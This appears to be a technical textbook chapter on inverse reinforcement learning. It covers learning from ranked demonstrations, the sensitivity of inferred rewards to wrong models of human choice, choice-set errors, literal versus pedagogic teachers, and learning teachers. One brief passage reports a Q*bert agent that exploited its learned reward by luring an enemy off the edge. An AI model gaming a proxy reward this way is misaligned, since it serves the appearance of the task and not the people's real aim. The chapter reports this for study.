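People can often tell a good performance from a bad one even if they can't perform well themselves. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses a ranking of poor demonstrations to infer what the teacher was trying to do. Its method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher total rewards. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare short clips from the demonstrations. A dozen demonstrations can be enough because they provide thousands of clips to compare.

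Ranking demonstrations excludes some degenerate explanations. A reward of 0 everywhere makes any demonstration look optimal, but it can't explain why one is better than another. A reward function with its signs reversed would rank them in the wrong order. The ranking also indicates a direction of improvement, which a system can follow beyond the best demonstration.

Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, with the demonstrations ranked by their true scores. An agent trained on the inferred reward beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four. It scored 221 in *Breakout*, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in *Hero*, where the best demonstration scored 13,235.

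A high score didn't always mean the inferred reward was right. In *Q\*bert*, the agent scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, although the inferred reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

The rankings can contain some errors. When workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked the demonstrations from videos, between 63% and 88% of the resulting comparisons were correct, depending on the game. An agent trained on these rankings still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues also got useful results by ranking an agent's attempts from earliest to latest, which assumes that the agent was improving.

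However, ranking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. The method assumes that people judge better than they act. That is reasonable for a video game with a clear aim, but a person who underestimates how long a paper will take may also give a high rank to a plan that leaves too little time. Kim and colleagues add that rankings don't help when the teachers are equally good overall but skilled at different things, as in their portal experiment.

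### Identifying beliefs and preferences in economics

Economists who study sequences of choices face a similar problem. In their dynamic discrete choice models, they fix most of the planner by assuming that people maximise expected reward, with random shocks that the economists can't see. They still have to separate what people want from what those people believe will happen and how patient they are.

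Rawat and Rust show why choices can't do this alone. When the scale of the random shocks is 1, the probabilities reveal only differences in the values of actions:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

With 10 states and 2 actions, the policy contains 10 separate numbers, while Rawat and Rust count 211 in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor together.

They also give a reward function, the logarithm of each choice probability, that fits any such behaviour perfectly. Suppose someone grinds beans with probability 0.69 and makes tea with probability 0.31, and always brews the coffee once the beans are ground. Grinding then gets a reward of log 0.69 = −0.37, making tea gets log 0.31 = −1.17, and brewing and drinking the coffee gets log 1 = 0. Under this reward function, the person grinds beans because they like grinding beans more than making tea, and the coffee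 itself is worth nothing. This is an extreme case of potential shaping, and it resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, whose reward function also restates the policy.

Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so they can estimate those beliefs from what happens. They usually fix the discount factor too. If they also know the reward of one action in every state, there are as many unknown rewards as facts about behaviour, and they can calculate the unknown rewards.

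For example, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction and assumed that giving up on a story is worth 0. This assumption fixes the value of reading each episode. But if readers feel bad about giving up, the model can fit their choices just as well and still get the rewards wrong. Its predictions of their choices at different prices could then be wrong too.

Economists can also fix the reward and infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this with professional tennis players, assuming that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption, together with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, let them infer how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. The approach suits tennis because few people would dispute what the players want.

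Rawat and Rust also describe results that use more varied observations. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can determine their reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes a known planner, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts who plan over different horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

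Sometimes every candidate reward function gives the same prediction, so we don't need to find the true one. Suppose we want to predict what the person in the kitchen would do if tea came with an extra reward of 0.5. They might like coffee twice as much as tea, or they might like both equally but enjoy grinding beans. Under both candidate reward functions, the value of tea rises from 1 to 1.5 while the value of the route to coffee stays at 1.8, so the probability of grinding beans falls from 0.69 to 0.57.

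## How far does a wrong teacher model distort the inferred reward?

Every method so far assumes some model of how people choose, and no model fits people exactly. We can count on a better model of people to give a better estimate of what they want if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, but not if they can cause large ones. Simulations by Chan and colleagues give some reason to worry, because treating a biased teacher as Boltzmann-rational sometimes did worse than ignoring the teacher.

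### A tiny error that ruins the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging. In both, the reward function depends on parameters θ, such as the value of coffee. The teacher has true parameters θ\* and follows a policy π\*. The reward learner assumes the teacher follows a different policy π̃ and picks the parameters θ̃ that make the teacher's actions most probable under that assumption.

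The error in the reward is the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*. The error in the model is the relative entropy, or KL divergence (D_KL), between the two policies. It grows when the teacher takes actions to which the model assigns low probability. The derivation of the Boltzmann formula used the same measure to represent the effort of thinking.

The discouraging theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. Take any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any ε above 0, however small. There is then a teacher for whom

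$$\sup_{\theta,\,s} D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) < \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sup_{\theta,\,\theta'}\|\theta - \theta'\|^2$$

The teacher model is almost right in every state and under every reward function, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrations consist of the teacher's most likely actions, so they are not rare mistakes.

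For example, suppose someone adds up to 10 grams of sugar to their tea, and θ is how sweet they like it. Under the assumed model, a person who likes sweet tea adds 8 grams with a probability density of 0.3 per gram, and a person who dislikes it does so with a density of 0.01. The reward learner observes 8 grams and infers that the person likes sweet tea. But the real teacher dislikes sweet tea, and their density jumps to 100 in a window a millionth of a gram wide around 8 grams. Anyone who knew this would conclude the opposite, because 100 is far more than 0.3. Yet the teacher adds an amount within that window only once in 10,000 cups, so the divergence from the assumed model is only about 0.0008.

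Hong and colleagues build a spike like this around every demonstrated action. They think it unlikely in practice, because the teacher's biases would have to fall exactly at the actions the system happened to observe. The sugar example suggests another reason to worry less. Eight grams is the teacher's most likely amount, but a teacher who lands in the window once in 10,000 cups will almost never give a set of demonstrations that all fall inside it.

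### When the damage stays in proportion

The encouraging theorem assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. When θ is a single number, this means that for some c above 0, and for every state, every action and every value of θ,

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial \theta^2}\,\log \pi(a \mid s;\theta) \le -c$$

If we plot the log-probability of an action against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. It therefore has only one peak, which excludes the sugar habit. (With several parameters, the same must hold in every direction.) Under this assumption,

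$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

The average on the right covers only the states that the teacher visits, so errors about situations that never arise don't count.

With unlimited data, θ̃ is the θ with the highest score, where the score is the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the teacher's actions. The score curves downward at a rate of at least c, so it is lower at θ\* than at θ̃ by at least c/2 times the squared error. The teacher's own policy scores higher than the assumed model at θ\* by exactly the divergence, and no model can score higher than that policy. So c/2 times the squared error can't exceed the divergence.

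Suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee, and the reward learner is given only that the difference lies between 0 and 2. At β = 1, the model predicts that the teacher will take tea 73% of the time, but they take it 78% of the time. The divergence is 0.0064 and c is 0.105, so by the theorem the error is at most 0.35. The reward learner infers a difference of 1.27, an error of 0.27. If the difference could be as large as 5, c would fall to 0.0066 and the limit on the squared error would be about 16 times higher, because a teacher who almost always takes tea reveals little about how much more they like it.

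Log-concavity can fail even when the teacher has no odd habits. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which moving up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the log-probability of moving up has two peaks. They warn that someone relying on the bound when the assumption fails could infer a very bad reward without knowing it.

They also work out what the theorem implies for particular biases. If the teacher discounts with γ\* and the model assumes γ̃, then

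$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\right] \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. A similar bound holds for a teacher with false beliefs about the transition probabilities. A smaller mistake therefore guarantees less damage, but the guarantee is very loose. In the kitchen, with two actions and rewards of at most 2, a model that assumes 0.9 for a teacher who uses 0.89 has a bound of 7.3. The actual divergence when the teacher chooses between making tea and grinding beans is about 0.00004.

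### Tests on simulated and human pilots

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases in the teacher cause proportionate errors in the inferred reward. In three small grids, a traveller could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The reward learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational teacher and inferred the goal's value. Some simulated teachers underestimated how often moves went astray and headed for the goal too readily. Others discounted future rewards too steeply and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed and actual teacher, and small divergences led to small errors.

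The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the reward learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from how a pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways. Others were agents whose training the researchers had cut short, to imitate people who are still learning the game. Each of these partly trained pilots had a fixed level of skill, though, so the experiment did not test teachers who improve while the system learns from them.

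The researchers also recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers treated the imitation policy as the true teacher, then gave the reward learner models of the teacher that mixed this policy with a near-optimal pilot in varying proportions. The error in the inferred reward fell as the imitation policy's share rose, and no small error in the model produced a terrible reward.

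This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Mixing in more of the right answer is the most direct way to improve a model, whereas researchers who improve a model of people usually fix one bias and leave others. The unknown part of the reward was also a single number in every experiment, which limits how a wrong model can distort the inferred reward.

### Errors that leave the reward intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors do no harm at all, given unlimited data. They treat a teacher model as a function f that turns each reward function into a policy, while the real teacher follows another function, g. The reward learner sees the policy g(R\*) and settles on a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) is the same policy. The model f is robust to g if this always gives an acceptable answer:

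$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \equiv R_2$$

The definition also requires that f give an acceptable answer when it is correct, that f and g differ, and that f be able to explain every policy g can produce.

"Acceptable" can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a system can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate apply both standards to three common models. In one of these, maximum causal entropy, which is related to Ziebart's method, the teacher maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably at each step.

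| Teacher model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the teacher takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The optimal model is fragile because the reward learner treats the teacher's actions as the best ones. If the teacher acts suboptimally, the learner gets the best actions wrong.

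The Boltzmann model leaves more room for error about how the teacher chooses. Suppose someone values coffee at 3, tea at 2 and cocoa at 0, and chooses coffee 80% of the time and tea and cocoa 10% each. No Boltzmann-rational person with these tastes would choose this way, but a reward learner using the model still infers correctly that coffee is best. It also infers that tea and cocoa are equally good, so it can't tell that the person would prefer tea if there were no coffee. With the short-sighted tea maker from the earlier examples, the learner is wrong even about which drink is best.

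With unlimited data, as assumed here, a wrong β only scales the inferred reward up or down. Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β caused harm, but their reward learner had only a few pieces of feedback, so overconfidence mattered.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for a much wider class of models. If potential shaping leaves a model's predictions unchanged, as it does for almost every sensible model, then the model isn't robust to a wrong discount factor in any environment where actions affect the next state. The result matters because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

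### Is a slightly wrong discount factor harmful?

These results seem to conflict with the bound that Hong and colleagues proved for the same mistake. In 2023, Skalse and Abate noted that their own standard was strict, since it required exactly the same optimal policies. Their 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to nearly correct policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

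The follow-up measures how far apart two reward functions are with a distance called STARC:

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s(R_1) - s(R_2)\|_2$$

s(R) is the smallest reward function that differs from R only by potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes, scaled to length 1. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate show that if the teacher model has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, however small the mistake, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

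In the kitchen example, a person values tea at 1, grinding at 0 and coffee at 2, and discounts with γ = 0.89, so the route to coffee is worth 1.78. A reward learner that assumes γ = 0.9 accepts any rewards that give the same total. It could infer 0 for grinding and 1.98 for coffee, which is nearly right. It could also infer −88.22 for grinding and 100 for coffee, because −88.22 + 0.9 × 100 is also 1.78. With the person's real discount factor, this second pair makes the route to coffee worth only 0.78, which is less than tea's 1, so a system that uses it makes tea. The 0.01 error in γ does little harm by itself, but here it is multiplied by a misplaced reward of nearly 100.

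Hong and colleagues exclude the second candidate by assuming that the data would determine a single reward function if the model were right. In their experiments, only one number was unknown. If the value of grinding is fixed at 0, the reward learner must infer 1.98 for coffee, and it makes the right drink. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues mostly did not examine the log-concavity assumption.

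The papers also disagree about what counts as a large error, and this would matter even if the reward were identifiable. Suppose grinding is known to be worth 0 and coffee is worth 1.13. At the person's real discount factor, γ = 0.89, the route to coffee is worth 1.006, just ahead of tea. A reward learner that assumes γ = 0.9 infers that coffee is worth 1.117, which would make the route worth 0.995 at the real discount factor, just behind tea. The person would then get tea and lose 0.006. The error in the reward is a negligible 0.00016 by the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, but it is 1, the maximum, by the STARC distance, because the two reward functions rank tea and coffee in opposite orders.

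Doubling every reward changes no decision but can produce a huge squared distance. STARC doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose two people differ only in that one values coffee 0.001 more than tea and the other values it 0.001 less. At β = 1, they take coffee 50.025% and 49.975% of the time, yet STARC puts them as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate use pairs like this to prove that no teacher model whose policies change smoothly with the reward is safe against small changes in the observed policy. Setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward function larger without making the person care more.

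So both sets of theorems are correct. If the form of the reward is known and only a few weights need fitting, a slightly wrong discount factor should cause limited error. If the system can assign any reward to any step, as a large neural network can, the error isn't guaranteed to be limited. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case and don't estimate how often a real system would learn rewards like −88.22 and 100 rather than 0 and 1.98. They suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions could remove such cases, provided the true reward function remains among the candidates.

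### Options the teacher never considered

A system can also be wrong about which options the teacher was choosing from, even if it correctly models how they choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, fuller packet in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

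If the teacher does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can detect the problem and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied choices the robot considers possible. In four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal, a simulated teacher picked the best route from a random set. The robot assumed the teacher had chosen from a different random set, and inferred the rewards for touching lava and for each extra step. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the teacher's real options, so it is negative when the mistake happens to help.

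| Options the robot assumed | Could the teacher pick the best option in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some extras | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and some extras | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some extras | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the real ones and some extras | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7.

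Freedman and colleagues illustrate such a disaster with a teacher who could take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the slightly less bad one. The robot's set of options left out the worse route and included shorter routes with less lava. The teacher's choice was the worst option in that set, so the robot inferred that the teacher liked lava and long routes. This can't happen when the robot's set contains every real option, because it then includes the routes that the teacher rejected as worse.

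The first two rows swap the robot's set with the teacher's, and their regrets have opposite signs. This happens whenever the teacher would pick the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero when every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. Real oversights are seldom so balanced. In a fifth grid, the simulated teacher considered only routes that ended at the goal, as a person might on hearing the word "goal". This excluded just one route in the robot's set, but it was the only one that avoided the lava altogether, and the regret was 0.67.

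The researchers suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. This would help prevent the disasters in the last row of the table, but it can also cause mistakes like the one in the peanut example, which happened because the robot assumed an option that the shopper didn't know they had.

### Acting or teaching?

A person who knows a robot is learning from them may act differently from someone who is just doing a task. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this situation as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot's later actions affect the human's reward, so the human has a reason to show the robot what the reward is. Researchers now often call such games assistance games.

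Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal teacher, who simply pursues the reward, from a pedagogic teacher, who chooses actions for what they will teach. A literal robot assumes a literal teacher, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one. For a demonstration d and a reward function r, with even priors, each is defined in terms of the one before:

$$\begin{aligned}
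\text{literal teacher:}\quad & P_0(d \mid r) \propto \exp(r(d)) \\
\text{literal robot:}\quad & P_0(r \mid d) \propto P_0(d \mid r) \\
\text{pedagogic teacher:}\quad & P_1(d \mid r) \propto P_0(r \mid d) \\
\text{pedagogic robot:}\quad & P_1(r \mid d) \propto P_1(d \mid r)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and wants to find out whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal teacher takes either route with equal probability, while a fully pedagogic teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the teacher walks on the pavement, a robot that assumes a literal teacher lowers its belief that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A robot that assumes a pedagogic teacher lowers it to zero, because that teacher would have used the grass. If the teacher was in fact literal, this second robot may be certain that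 the grass is forbidden when it is allowed. The opposite mismatch is milder, because a robot that takes a pedagogic teacher to be literal only learns less than it could.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Write U for that payoff, with two letters for the kind of teacher and then the kind of robot (L for literal, P for pedagogic):

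$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for the pedagogic teacher. The second holds because the pedagogic teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal teacher does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for the literal teacher. A robot that doesn't know which kind of teacher it has therefore risks less by assuming a literal one.

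To test this on people, they reused data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues with 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could be safe or lose the worker 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group also earned money for the points of a second person, who would see their demonstration and then play on a different grid. These teachers visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

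As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot inferred the reward less accurately from literal people than the literal robot did from people who were trying to teach. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, where the theory had predicted it would do better. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the advantage didn't appear even though the pedagogic model came from cognitive science and used the settings that best matched these demonstrations. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how pedagogic they are, which harms the pedagogic robot more, and they found some evidence for this. However, estimating how pedagogic each person was didn't help.

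A pedagogic robot can also do better than a literal one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person finish a block structure. One possible goal needs two more blocks on the side, and the other needs one on the side and one on top. The person places a block on the side. A person with the first goal must do this, and a literal person with the second goal does it half the time. A literal robot that gave the first goal a probability of 0.2 therefore raises it only to 0.33, so it still favors the second goal and adds a block on top. Someone who wants the first structure cannot stop it from building the second. A pedagogic robot takes a block on the side to mean the first goal and a block on top to mean the second, so a person who understands this always gets the structure they want.

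Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to control, even if its model of people is inaccurate. However, their results assume almost perfectly rational players and come from computation rather than from people building with a robot. If the prior of 0.2 is accurate and the person is literal, the literal robot in this example builds the right structure 80% of the time and the pedagogic robot 60% of the time. With a pedagogic person, the figures are 80% and 100%, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice only if enough people are pedagogic.

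### Better predictions, worse rewards

Milli and Dragan found that replacing a wrong teacher model with one that better predicts people's demonstrations can lead to worse inferences about the reward.

A model predicts well if it gives a high probability to what the person did. To infer the reward well, it must give that behaviour a higher probability under the true reward function than under false ones. Suppose one model gives the behaviour a probability of 0.4 under the true reward function and 0.2 under a false one, while a second model gives it 0.6 and 0.7. If the two reward functions start out equally likely, the first model raises the probability of the true one to 0.67 and the second lowers it to 0.46, even though the second model gave the behaviour a higher probability under both reward functions.

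Steinhardt and Evans had already described the danger in a 2017 essay, using the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model in which they are working toward the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing between the models by predictive accuracy would then favour the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

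Incomplete data can make this distortion worse. A website may record someone reading course notes every evening, but not the exam they were studying for. A system may also wrongly assume that people have information they lack. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a system that assumes they knew may conclude that they wanted a walk.

A model that doesn't account for procrastination can also infer the wrong reward. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. By day six, a model that assumes she is noisily optimal assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Once she does it, the model's best explanation for the whole sequence is noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability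 to her not caring.

Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable but not certain that the right model will predict behavior best once the data are detailed enough. Such data could show, for example, that someone studies differently from how they would read for pleasure. But they point out that language models that treated text as a simple chain of words had long predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to think the structure was real.

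They tentatively suggest giving extra weight to predictions closely tied to the reward. For the person with 99 days of boring work, one such prediction is what that person does on day 101. Someone who enjoyed the work will carry on, and someone who did it for the goal will stop.

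## What can be inferred from a teacher who is still learning?

Suppose two people with the same tastes each buy a coffee grinder. One grinder jams on the first morning, and its owner makes tea for the rest of the week. The other works, and its owner has coffee every day. If both people would enjoy coffee more than tea, the first is making a mistake. The mistake recurs every morning, so it isn't a random slip, but it came from one unlucky outcome and a few good cups would correct it, so it isn't a fixed bias either.

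A learning teacher's errors depend on what has happened to them so far. The standard noisy model can't represent this because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution over policies allows errors to persist, but a walker modeled this way picks a route once and won't change it after a bad morning. To interpret a week of choosing tea correctly, a reward learner has to know about the jam and how this person responds to bad luck.

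### A teacher made of two rules

Giles and Chan describe such a teacher with a policy rule F, which turns the teacher's present beliefs w into a policy, and an update rule L, which turns those beliefs and the latest trajectory τ into new beliefs:

$$\pi_i = F(w_i), \qquad w_{i+1} = L(w_i, \tau_i)$$

In the experiments, the teacher's beliefs are a table of estimated values for every action in every state, all starting at 0. The policy rule is the Boltzmann formula, applied to these estimates instead of the true values. After each trajectory, the teacher revises the estimate for every action they took by averaging in a new figure. A direct evaluation teacher uses the discounted reward that actually followed the action. A Q-learning teacher uses the immediate reward plus the discounted value they currently expect from the next state. Other teachers blend the two in a proportion set by λ, which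 ranges from 0 for pure Q-learning to 1 for pure direct evaluation.

The teacher learns from rewards that the reward learner can't see. The algorithm gets around this by simulating one copy of the teacher for each candidate reward function:

1. Give every copy the same starting beliefs, and every reward function its prior probability.
2. When a trajectory arrives, calculate how likely each copy was to take those actions, given what that copy believes at this point.
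3. Multiply the probability of each reward function by that likelihood, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Work out what rewards the trajectory would have brought under each reward function, and let the matching copy learn from them.
5. Return to step 2 with the next trajectory.

Without step 4, this would be ordinary Bayesian inference about a stationary teacher.

### What a change of behaviour reveals

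Giles and Chan's simplest example has two buttons and two kinds of fruit. Button A gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana with probability ε, and button B does the reverse. The teacher prefers either apples or bananas, and the reward learner initially assigns each preference a probability of 1/2.

At ε = 0.5, each button gives either fruit half the time. A stationary Boltzmann-rational teacher knows this and presses both buttons equally often, whichever fruit they prefer, so the reward learner can't infer their preference however long it watches.

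A learning teacher doesn't know that the buttons are the same. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, β = 1, and the teacher takes the first result from a button as their estimate of its value. They press A and get an apple. If they prefer apples, they now value A at 1 and the untried B at 0, so they press A again with probability 0.73. If they prefer bananas, they value A at −1 and press it again with probability 0.27. A second press of A therefore raises an observer's belief that the teacher prefers apples from 0.5 to 0.73, while a switch to B lowers it to 0.27. The teacher's reaction to the fruit is evidence of their preference even though they are wrong to think that the choice of button matters.

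The learning teacher is equally informative at every value of ε, because the reward learner sees which fruit came out. The stationary teacher is less informative when the buttons are less reliable. With the same numbers, the stationary teacher presses the better button 88% of the time at ε = 0 but 60% at ε = 0.4. Giles and Chan found that, over two presses, the stationary teacher revealed more when ε was small and the learning teacher revealed more when ε was large.

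All this requires the reward learner to assume the update rule that the person actually uses. Some people expect luck to even out, so after getting an apple from A, they think it is due to give a banana. If they want another apple, they will switch to B, and a reward learner that assumes the rule above will infer that they prefer bananas. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of opposites again, with the update rule in place of the planner.

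A teacher's behaviour while learning can also distinguish reward functions that lead to the same behaviour once the teacher knows the task. In the kitchen with γ = 0.9, one person values grinding at 0 and coffee at 2, and another values grinding at 0.9 and coffee at 1. They behave alike when they know the kitchen. Suppose both are new to it, learn by Q-learning, and make coffee on the first morning. The first person's estimate for grinding stays at 0, because grinding brought them no reward and they didn't yet know the value of having ground beans. The second person's estimate rises to 0.9. Both still value tea at 0 because they haven't tried it, so at β = 1 the first person grinds beans the next morning with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.71.

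In a four-state MDP, Giles and Chan tested four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping. With stationary teachers, the probability of the true reward function stayed at its starting value of 25%. With direct-evaluation teachers at β = 5, it rose to nearly 100% over 500 trajectories.

That result depends on the system knowing what the teacher expected at the start. Suppose someone has the first person's tastes but guessed from the beginning that ground beans were worth 1. Their estimate for grinding also rises to 0.9 after the first morning, and from then on they behave exactly like the second person. If the system doesn't know what each teacher initially expected, it can't tell these two people apart.

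In small random MDPs, a single trajectory from a learning teacher was less informative than one from a stationary teacher, but 200 of them together were more informative. Giles and Chan's explanation is that a stationary teacher repeatedly shows how to do the task well, while a learning teacher's changes of behaviour show how much they liked each thing they tried.

### Choosing the wrong kind of teacher

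A larger test used a 5-by-5 grid of ice with one hole and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. When the reward learner had the right model, Q-learning teachers could be more informative than stationary ones at β = 2, but were less informative at β = 10.

The researchers then had the reward learner treat Q-learning teachers as stationary, and stationary teachers as Q-learning ones. In both cases, the average probability of the true reward function after 181 trajectories was barely above the 4% it would have if all 25 options were equally likely. Multiplying so many likelihoods rarely leaves the probabilities even, so the reward learner was probably confident in a wrong answer in most runs.

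When trajectories were used one at a time, the earliest gave the worst results. Later ones were more useful because the learning teacher was getting closer to the behaviour the reward learner assumed. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before their demonstrations are recorded.

Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less harm than treating the teacher as stationary, except in the most extreme mismatches, which did about as badly. When the teacher's true λ was 0.5, the reward learner gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. This is encouraging because a real person's λ is unlikely to be known. But the reward learner had the correct values for everything else, including β and the starting estimates. All of these teachers were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn by rules like these.

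### Reading the reward from the improvement

Simulating a copy of the teacher for each reward function works with 25 candidates but not with millions. Other methods assume something about how the teacher improves and calculate the reward from that:

| Assumption about the teacher | What reveals the reward | Teachers in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Each policy is better than the last | How the probabilities of actions shift from one policy to the next | Simulated |
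| Each policy is a step in the direction that increases reward fastest | The direction and size of the steps | Simulated |
| The steps are also small | The same, with each policy pieced together from a few neighbouring trajectories | Simulated |
| The teacher explores by a known rule | When the teacher gives up on each option | Simulated |
| The teacher does about as well as any one fixed choice would have done | Which reward makes the teacher's choices least regrettable | 120 people |

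In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) make the first of these assumptions. They imagine Alice learning a board game by playing against her grandfather, while Bob, who doesn't speak their language, watches. Alice stops once she can beat her grandfather, who isn't an expert. If Bob can work out the aim of the game from how her play improved, he may be able to beat them both.

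Their teacher wants reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and α sets the size of the bonus. Starting from a policy π₁, the teacher works out Q(s, a), the value of taking action a and then carrying on with π₁. A "soft policy improvement" step gives the next policy:

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, except that the values assume the teacher will go on acting as they do now, not optimally. Taking logarithms shows that α log π₂ equals Q apart from an amount that is the same for every action in a state. Such amounts correspond to potential shaping, so we can treat α log π₂ as the action values for a shaped version of the reward. Action values are the immediate reward plus what follows, so subtracting what follows leaves the reward:

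$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\right]$$

The second term measures how much the teacher changed their behaviour in the states that the action leads to.

Suppose a beginner in the kitchen chooses at random between making tea and grinding beans. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, after one improvement step they grind beans with probability 0.69. The formula gives grinding a reward of −0.37, tea −1.17 and coffee 0. The second term is zero because there is only one thing to do with ground beans. Rawat and Rust's reward function, which is made of log-probabilities, gives the same figures and has the same drawback, that the coffee itself seems to be worth nothing.

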